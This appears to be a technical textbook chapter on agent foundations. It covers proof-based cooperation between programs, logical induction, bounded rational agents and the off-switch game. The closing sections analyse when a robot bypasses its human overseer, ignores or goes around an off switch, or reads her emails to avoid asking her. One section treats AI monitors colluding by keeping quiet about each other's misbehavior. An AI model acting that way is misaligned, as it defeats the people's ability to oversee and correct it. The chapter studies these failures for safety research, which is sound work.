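1. Suppose PA proves $\Psi$. Checking a finite proof is a mechanical calculation, so PA also proves that it proves $\Psi$. Together with $\Psi$ itself, this gives a proof of $C$.
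2. A proof of $C$ makes both FairBots cooperate. So if PA proves $\Psi$, both cooperate.
3. The last sentence is exactly $\Psi$. We have therefore proved $\Psi$, using only steps that PA can carry out.
4. Since PA proves $\Psi$, step 1 gives a proof of $C$. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

The argument never works through "the first proves that the second proves that the first proves", because $\Psi$ refers to its own provability directly.

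FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails, and PA cannot prove that any such search fails without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore searches for this second proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

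### Putting a limit on the search

FairBot is idealized as able to search through every possible proof. Against DefectBot there is no proof of cooperation to find, so a program that actually ran this search would never make a move. Barasz and colleagues avoided this problem by treating their agents as formulas in arithmetic, which count as defecting if no proof exists. They remarked that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that with the right parameters all their results would hold for real programs.

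Step 1 above may fail when proof length is limited. The proof that PA proves $\Psi$ may be longer than the proof of $\Psi$, and the proof of $C$ is longer still, so a program that only searches proofs of up to $k$ characters might find the shorter proofs but miss the longer ones. Critch (2016) worked out when all the proofs fit within the limit, and published the result as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

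Let $S$ be the proof system, and write $\Box_n\varphi$ for "$S$ has a proof of $\varphi$ with at most $n$ characters". Let $p[k]$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $f$ be an increasing computable function. Suppose that for some $k_1$,

$$S \vdash \forall k > k_1\ \left(\Box_{f(k)}\,p[k] \to p[k]\right).$$

Then there is a threshold $k_2$ such that

$$S \vdash \forall k > k_2\ \ p[k].$$

The theorem needs four assumptions about the efficiency of $S$, listed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). $S$ must be able to express every computable function, write the number $k$ in roughly $\log k$ characters, and introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof. If $S$ has a proof of $n$ characters, it must also be able to verify that proof in at most $e^* n$ characters, for some constant $e^*$. Under these assumptions, $f(k)$ only needs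 to grow faster than $\log k$. Critch's original theorem allows verification to take more characters than this, but requires a longer search.

Critch and colleagues applied the theorem to DupocBot($k$), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all strings of up to $k$ characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects, so unlike FairBot it always makes a move. Let $p[k]$ be the statement that DupocBot($k$) cooperates with its own copy, and let $f(k) = k$. If $p[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, DupocBot($k$) finds it and cooperates, which makes $p[k]$ true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and two copies of DupocBot($k$) cooperate for all large enough $k$.

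The programs find the proof within their limit of $k$ characters because a single proof covers every $k$ above the threshold, and applying it to a particular $k$ adds characters only in proportion to the number of digits in $k$. Suppose the general proof has a million characters and applying it adds 100 for each binary digit of $k$. At $k = 2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, the full proof has 1,002,100 characters, which is within the limit.

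When Critch and colleagues presented the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot($k$) defect for large $k$, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, though many readers expected cooperation to be easier for CupodBot. With a small $k$, the two copies would cooperate, because no proof would fit. CupodBot(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, since no proof about DefectBot fits in ten characters, while CupodBot($10^9$) has enough room for a proof and defects.

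DupocBot cooperates with any opponent that reliably cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, even if the opponent isn't a copy of DupocBot. Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability $q$. When two of these programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least $2q - 1$, which is 0.8 if $q$ is 0.9.

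### The 2026 formalization

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, re-proved these results in the proof checker Lean. Critch's theorem covers any proof system that meets his conditions, whereas they built one particular system, Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions, and proved the properties they needed. The system can express every computable function because it contains Peano arithmetic, and its binary notation keeps numbers compact. The new proof does not use abbreviations.

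The remaining task, bounding the work needed to verify a proof, took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this work is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the proof. They did not show that it is linear, but the polynomial bound is enough because the argument only has to verify proofs that are very short compared with $k$. Critch's general theorem already allowed for a polynomial bound, so the advance is a proof that a specific system meets the theorem's condition.

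A bound of degree 16 is still very loose. If the proofs to be verified had $\log_2 k$ characters, the bound, ignoring constants, would be $(\log_2 k)^{16}$, which stays below $k$ only once $k$ exceeds about $3 \times 10^{32}$. The true threshold could be far lower, but nobody has calculated one for any standard system. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest $k$ at which they cooperate.

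Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues also proved this for every $k$, but only for proof systems in which exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns every valid proof into a valid proof of equal length. The same exchange turns each program into the other, so in such a system the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues had considered this argument and rejected it because a proof system need not have this symmetry, but Duclaux and colleagues designed theirs to have it.

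They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues, which stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects needs little added to become a proof of that statement. A proof that it defects would therefore lead it to defect, and by Löb's theorem it defects against every program once $k$ is large enough. This also answers an open question about DupocBot against DIMCID, since both must defect.

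The PrudentBot result has been harder to recover. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that limits both of its searches to $k$ characters. This version defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on an unsolved problem in logic. To cooperate, it has to prove that another program's search of length $k$ fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit into about $k$ characters. The unlimited PrudentBot avoided this problem by using a stronger proof system. The only equivalent for limited searches is a higher limit, and a version with a higher limit for its second search might still restore the original theorem. The same problem leaves 9 of the 78 pairings among the paper's twelve main programs undecided, including one that Critch and colleagues had listed as open.

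### When cooperation is collusion

Some methods for supervising AI systems, such as debate (covered in a later case), have the systems check or argue against each other. If two systems that are supposed to report each other's misbehavior both keep quiet, they are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma at the expense of the people relying on them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore asked how much two programs need to know about each other to collude.

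The researchers used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and the payoffs given at the start of this case. With full access to source code, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but there were also equilibria in which everybody cooperated. In all of the cooperative equilibria, both players used DupocBot at least one-ninth of the time. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation.

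Next they gave each program only a probability distribution over which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of opponents with which it would cooperate was high enough. With a required probability of 0.8 and information that reflected how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold fell to 14% when the required probability was 0.5, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

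These figures depend on the choice of eight programs and on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 96% of populations still reached full cooperation when source code was fully readable, but there was no longer a single threshold when it was only partly readable. Duclaux and colleagues expect more collusion with more transparency in advanced language models too, but they tested only these small programs.

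### What still has to hold

The theorem no longer needs unlimited search, but each program must still be able to read the code that the other will actually run. Suppose instead that each designer can always swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomization are then those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. For example, testing a program from the outside doesn't help if it can behave differently whenever it isn't being tested.

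The proof system must also prove only true statements, or opponents could exploit DupocBot, and it must be able to verify its own proofs with little computation. The opponent must be simple enough to analyze, because DupocBot defects against a cooperator whose code is too complex for a proof to fit within the limit. This is a serious obstacle for neural networks. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on interpreting the networks' internal computations will eventually let other programs reason about them.

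A limited search can still take far too long, because going through strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Levine describes an alternative in which a program simulates its opponent but acts without simulating it some small fraction of the time, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Critch and colleagues reply that search order doesn't affect their theorem. If both DupocBots tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a version with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer, but Duclaux and colleagues still found the searches impractical to run and determined every outcome by proof.

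## Probabilities for reasoners who do not know every logical consequence

DupocBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, even if cooperation looks very likely. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some confidence in what the program will do before it has a proof. Probability theory is the obvious tool for this, but its axioms assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner who obeys them is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes.

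To see why, let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, and suppose that it is true. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then $\varphi$" is a theorem of arithmetic. The axioms require that $P(A) \leq P(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$, so

$$P(\varphi) \geq P(1+1=2) = 1.$$

Someone who has not calculated the digit and gives $\varphi$ a probability of 0.1 has broken the axioms. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950.

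The usual argument for the axioms, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats probabilities as betting prices. Someone who gives $\varphi$ a probability of 0.1 should be willing to buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if $\varphi$ is true. If the prices break the axioms, a bookmaker can construct a *Dutch book*, a set of bets on which the reasoner loses money in every logically possible case. But the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 7 can buy the ticket for ten cents and be certain to make ninety. The reasoner could have avoided this loss only by doing the calculation too.

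More computing power would not fully solve the problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computable function can obey the axioms and give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1. If one did, we could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, keeping either the sentence or its negation each time so that everything kept so far has a positive joint probability. This would produce a computable and consistent list that settles every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The best we can hope for is a limit-computable function, like the reflective oracles described earlier.

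### Attempts before 2016

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined probabilities over sentences as *coherent* if theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. In 2012 Abram Demski described a computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. Coherence in the limit guarantees little at any earlier time. A reasoner could be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, and correct itself only when the program finishes.

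*Inductive coherence*, which Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein and others proposed in 2016, also constrains the probabilities before they reach their limit. For example, if a fast program lists triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true, then the probabilities given to the $n$th triple on day $n$ must add up to nearly 1 for large $n$, even if nobody yet knows which sentence is true. These conditions constrain how probabilities relate to one another, but they don't cover statistical patterns such as how often 7 appears in the digits of $\pi$.

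### A market in sentences

Later that year, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) weakened the betting argument itself. It considered only bookmakers with limited computing power, and required that none of them could win unlimited amounts at limited risk.

"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a sentence $\varphi$ is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, is the reasoner's probability for $\varphi$ on that day, and anyone may buy or sell at that price.

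A *deductive process* produces a growing list of theorems. On day $n$ the list $D_n$ might contain every sentence with a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of at most $n$ characters. A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many worlds that are plausible early on contain contradictions that nobody has yet discovered.

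A *trader* produces a strategy $T_n$ for each day, using an amount of computing time that is at most polynomial in $n$. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to that day into orders to buy or sell. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the orders. If $\mathbb{W}$ is the true world, the trader's net worth after $n$ days is $\mathbb{W}\left(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\right)$, counting both cash and shares. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

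$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a market that satisfies it is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 20, then on day 19 the trader has lost \$9.50 in some plausible worlds. From day 20 every share is certainly worth a dollar, so the trader is \$10 ahead and gains another 50 cents every day. The trader therefore exploits the market.

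A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose shares in $\varphi$ cost 20 cents and shares in $\psi$ cost 30 cents, and the deductive process proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but never proves either one. Together, one share of each costs 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least a dollar in every plausible world.

### Why such a market exists

It isn't obvious that any prices can satisfy the criterion, because the prices depend on the traders' orders and the orders depend on the prices. Let $\chi$ be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A share of $\chi$ is worth a dollar if its price is below 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would always profit. The continuity requirement excludes this trader, because a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must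 do neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues first find prices that a single trader cannot beat. For a set of prices $\mathbb{V}$, let $T(\mathbb{V})[\varphi]$ be the number of shares of $\varphi$ the trader would buy, with sales counted as negative. Now adjust each price by adding this number, while keeping the result between 0 and 1:

$$\text{fix}(\mathbb{V})(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min\big(1,\ \mathbb{V}(\varphi) + T(\mathbb{V})[\varphi]\big)\big).$$

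Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. For example, if the trader buys $0.6 - p$ shares when the price is $p$, the adjusted price is always 60 cents, and at that price the trader does not trade. If it buys one share whatever the price, the only unchanged price is a dollar.

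The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to such a fixed point that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. Over all days, the trader gains at most one dollar.

To deal with every polynomial-time trader at once, the algorithm combines them into a pool. It lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and lets the $k$th trader start on day $k$. One trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's profits, so the algorithm also gives the traders budgets. A trader with a budget of $b$ has its orders scaled down so that it can never lose more than $b$ dollars in any plausible world. The pool contains each trader once with every whole-dollar budget, and gives trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The pool's total losses are therefore at most

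$$\sum_{k \geq 1} \sum_{b \geq 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

Suppose some polynomial-time trader could exploit the market. Its potential losses are limited, so a large enough budget would not change its trades. Its contribution to the pool's profits would grow without limit, while the rest of the pool could lose at most two dollars, so the pool would exploit the market too. But the algorithm sets each day's prices at an approximate fixed point against the pool, so the pool never gains more than a dollar. Therefore no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

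### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive their other theorems by showing that if a property failed, some trader could exploit the market. For example, every price converges to a limit,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi).$$

If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense. For example, if a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then make five cents a day.

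If PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, the next for 25 cents, and so on, getting infinitely many shares for a dollar. There would always be a plausible world in which all of them pay.

The criterion also produces accurate prices long before proofs arrive. If a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, then

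$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1,$$

however long the proofs are. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. Let $\varphi_n$ say that its output on input $n$ is one of these three numbers. The deductive process may confirm $\varphi_n$ only after running the program for an enormous time. But if the market kept pricing $\varphi_n$ below 99 cents on day $n$, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the run to finish, and collect a dollar. From some day onwards, the market therefore prices each new $\varphi_n$ above 99 cents by day $n$.

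Another theorem concerns calibration. Suppose every $\varphi_n$ is either provable or refutable, and the market prices $\varphi_n$ near 80 cents on day $n$ infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%. It may not converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of $\pi$ determines whether each block is entirely true or entirely false. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for every sentence, but at the end of a long true block, most of the sentences priced at 50 cents so far are true.

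The market also assigns probabilities to facts that it can't yet compute, such as distant digits of $\pi$. Let $\varphi_n$ be the statement that a certain digit of $\pi$ is a 7, where the position of the digit grows so fast with $n$ that no trader can calculate the digit by day $n$. Assume that no available strategy can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ then converges to 0.1.

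If the market kept charging 13 cents instead, a trader could sell a share, wait until the deductive process reached the digit, and then sell another. For every 100 shares it would receive \$13 and pay out about \$10. If the price stayed at 7 cents, the trader could buy shares, spending \$7 for every \$10 it received. Either way, it could repeat this forever. The price of any one of these sentences still moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process has settled it. Eells's bookmaker can still win ninety cents on a digit he has calculated, because the criterion rules out only unlimited winnings by polynomial-time strategies.

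### Trusting one's own future beliefs

An agent deciding whether to build a successor has to judge conclusions that it has not reached yet. If it accepts only what Peano arithmetic (PA) proves and wants to approve its successor's future proofs in advance, it must prove "if PA proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every $\varphi$. Löb's theorem rules this out if PA is consistent, so the agent cannot approve even its own future proofs in this way. Alignment researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

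A logical inductor can trust its future beliefs in a weaker, probabilistic sense. Its prices are computable, so sentences about later prices are themselves sentences of arithmetic and have prices today. If $f(n)$ is some day after $n$, and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expected value according to the prices on day $n$, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big] \to 0.$$

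In other words, today's price approaches the price that the market expects to set later. The self-trust theorem says, roughly, that

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi_n \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

where $\gtrsim$ allows for an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. Suppose a logical inductor gives $\varphi_n$ a probability of 30% today. On the assumption that it will later give $\varphi_n$ more than 95%, its probability today is already about 95% or higher. It doesn't have to know the later reasoning.

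This inequality would be false if read literally. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, $\varphi_n$ is false, so its probability on that assumption should be 0. The exact theorem avoids this problem by using a condition that switches on gradually as the later price rises above $p$. The market prices such sentences ever closer to 50 cents, so that no trader can reliably predict on which side the price will fall.

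This kind of trust comes from experience instead of proof. If PA is consistent, a logical inductor based on it never becomes certain of that, because PA can't prove its own consistency. But for any computable function $f$, however fast-growing, the inductor's probability that PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The self-trust theorem covers only the same inductor's later beliefs, so an agent with a differently designed successor would need a further argument to trust that successor, as well as a theory of how beliefs should lead to actions.

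### Guarantees without deadlines

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days never stops a market from being a logical inductor, so a logical inductor could price every sentence at zero for the first million days. The theorems guarantee that the errors eventually become small but don't give a useful bound on when. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly criticizes the theory for not effectively estimating how much computation a task needs and for putting no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

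Mercier and colleagues argue that a probability computable only in the limit is useless to finite reasoners. They write that statisticians also rely on limits, but have guarantees about how fast their estimates converge. Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical induction, but its limiting prices $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ are also computable only in the limit. A defender can correctly reply that the prices $\mathbb{P}_n$ are computable and that the theorems on early learning are about them, but those theorems don't give a rate of convergence either.

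The algorithm is also too slow to use. Each day it tries one set of prices after another, checking each set against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, and 100 sentences can be labelled in about $10^{30}$ ways. Even a faster version might be hard to learn from, because Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the algorithm's way of updating beliefs is not very transparent.

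Logical induction also gives up one of Gaifman's requirements, that confidence in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more instances. No computable procedure can satisfy this requirement and also become coherent in the limit. A logical inductor never becomes certain of a law that is true but unprovable.

### From beliefs to actions

An agent that uses a logical inductor's prices to choose the action with the highest expected utility may, like AIXI, never learn about actions it doesn't try. If its program always chooses action $a$, traders can't profit from correcting a bad estimate of the utility of action $b$. Choosing at random now and then would solve this, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, did not want rationality to require randomness.

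A choice between two options illustrates the difficulty. The first pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always picks the better option cannot exist, because it would know its own choice in advance and would therefore know that the other option was better.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid asking what the untaken option would have paid. In each round $t$, their agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as $\alpha_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it satisfies two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

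$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha_t - r_t) \leq 0.$$

The other condition prevents it from ignoring good advice. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. It gathers this evidence by following the recommendation in a set of test rounds $M$. In the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, the hypothesis's record

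$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \leq T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must fall towards minus infinity.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure amount $x_t$ or a bet that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of $\pi$. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly $x_t$. This promise always holds, so the agent can't go on estimating less than $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average in the test rounds, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. So in the long run the agent must estimate at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5, and since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. It can do this only by almost always taking the bet when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the sure amount when $x_t$ is above 0.5. By the same reasoning, it learns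 to take the sure 0.5 in the paradoxical choice.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses also receive small allowances, so poor ones can bid again. The auction needs no search for a fixed point, so the agent takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers. If they run in time of order $g(t)$, the agent runs in time of order $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can grow as slowly as one likes.

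The guarantees still hold only in the limit. The agent also maximizes only the current round's reward, and it may have to test bad advice infinitely often, which is dangerous in an environment with traps.

When two of these agents play each other, they can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each considers only the current round. But they can also settle arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone, so the theory doesn't predict cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether a stronger version of their criterion could also give the agent coherent beliefs like those of a logical inductor.

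## The off-switch game without a correct model or a fully informed human

An agent that has learned to predict its rewards well may still resist being switched off, because it gets no reward afterwards. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. The robot in the paper has the goal of satisfying the human's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are and treats her use of the switch as evidence about them.

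The off-switch game is a simple *assistance game*, in which an AI system and a human share a payoff that only the human knows at the start. The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel, that is worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, for a payoff of $U$.
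- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it act, for a payoff of $U$, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human allows the action whenever $U$ is at least 0, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Without her, the robot can get at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. Its incentive to wait is the difference,

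$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The incentive is never negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as both $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, the incentive is strictly positive.

Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 8 = 2.8$. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action when it is bad. The difference of 3.2 is the expected harm she prevents. Even if the robot were 99% sure the action was good, waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting only 9.82.

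The theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers an expected utility maximizer's expected payoff. The off-switch result holds only because the human's decision depends on $U$. If the switch were triggered at random, so that the action went ahead with probability $p$ whatever the value of $U$, waiting would be worth $2.8p$, which is never more than the $2.8$ expected from acting.

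### Human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered humans who make mistakes. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, they point out, should not offer the child an off switch. They assumed that the human allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

so that she makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If $\beta$ is close to 0 she is nearly always right, and if it is very large she is tossing a coin. In the example, waiting is worth about 3.4 when $\beta$ is 10, so the robot still waits. When $\beta$ is 20, waiting is worth about 2.5 and the robot acts without asking.

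If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how steeply her probability of approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the robot's loss if her interventions were random, and the first is its gain from the fact that they depend on $U$.

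More uncertainty therefore makes the robot more willing to wait. But in calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human benefited most when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and the particular model of error. Let $e_+$ be the probability that the human blocks a good action, and $e_-$ the probability that she allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

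$$P(U \geq 0)\,(1-e_+)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U \geq 0] + P(U<0)\,e_-\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U<0],$$

which in the example is $6(1-e_+) - 3.2e_-$. If she makes both mistakes with probability $e$, this is $6 - 9.2e$, and waiting beats acting only while $e$ is below about 0.35.

If the human approves every action, including bad ones, waiting for her is worth 2.8, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by bypassing her. The robot has a reason to bypass her only if she sometimes blocks good actions and those refusals lose more value than her correct refusals save.

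How many mistakes the robot will tolerate depends on its confidence. If it gives the action a probability $q$ of being good, it waits only while

$$e < \frac{8(1-q)}{10q + 8(1-q)}.$$

The limit is 35% when $q$ is 0.6 and 0.8% when $q$ is 0.99. When $q$ is 1, the robot tolerates no mistakes.

### A robot that is wrong about its goal

If the human errs with probability $e$, a robot that is certain that $U$ is +10 expects to lose $10e$ by waiting for her decision, so it bypasses her even if she errs only once in a thousand times. If $U$ is really −8, she loses 8, whereas she would have lost 0.008 on average had the robot waited. The theorem guarantees deference only if the robot assigns some probability to the true value of $U$, which is the realizability assumption applied to human goals.

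In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a series of games in which a programming mistake violates this assumption. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early form of the assistance game. The human knows a number $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The human recommends a route, and the robot decides which to take.

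With probability 10%, the robot has a sign error in its code and values the risky route at $2 + 52\theta$. It believes this route is worth 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the route whatever she recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the result is −50, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so her expected payoff is at most $0.95 \times 2 - 2.5 = -0.6$, however good her advice.

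Carey then added an off switch partway along the risky route and tried several ways of making the robot respect it.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best expected payoff for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The code forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can go around the switch | Goes around it | Negative |
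| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| The same, with a reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned | Shuts down if going around costs it anything, and goes around if that earns it anything | 0.9 or negative |

The faulty robot may be quite uncertain about $\theta$, but it is certain about the sign, which is wrong. Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on an error-free prior and reward function. He would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify. But his third game shows that such a module isn't enough if the rest of the robot has a reason to avoid it.

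Milli and colleagues proposed making the robot obey for a trial period while it checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that a robot protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction if it has an error of another kind.

### Other sources of information and the cost of asking

Even a robot with a correct model may not need the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game her decision is the only source of information about $U$. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn $U$ from one of them and then decide. In the example, a robot that could learn $U$ from her old emails would expect 6 from reading them, compared with $6 - 9.2e$ from asking her.

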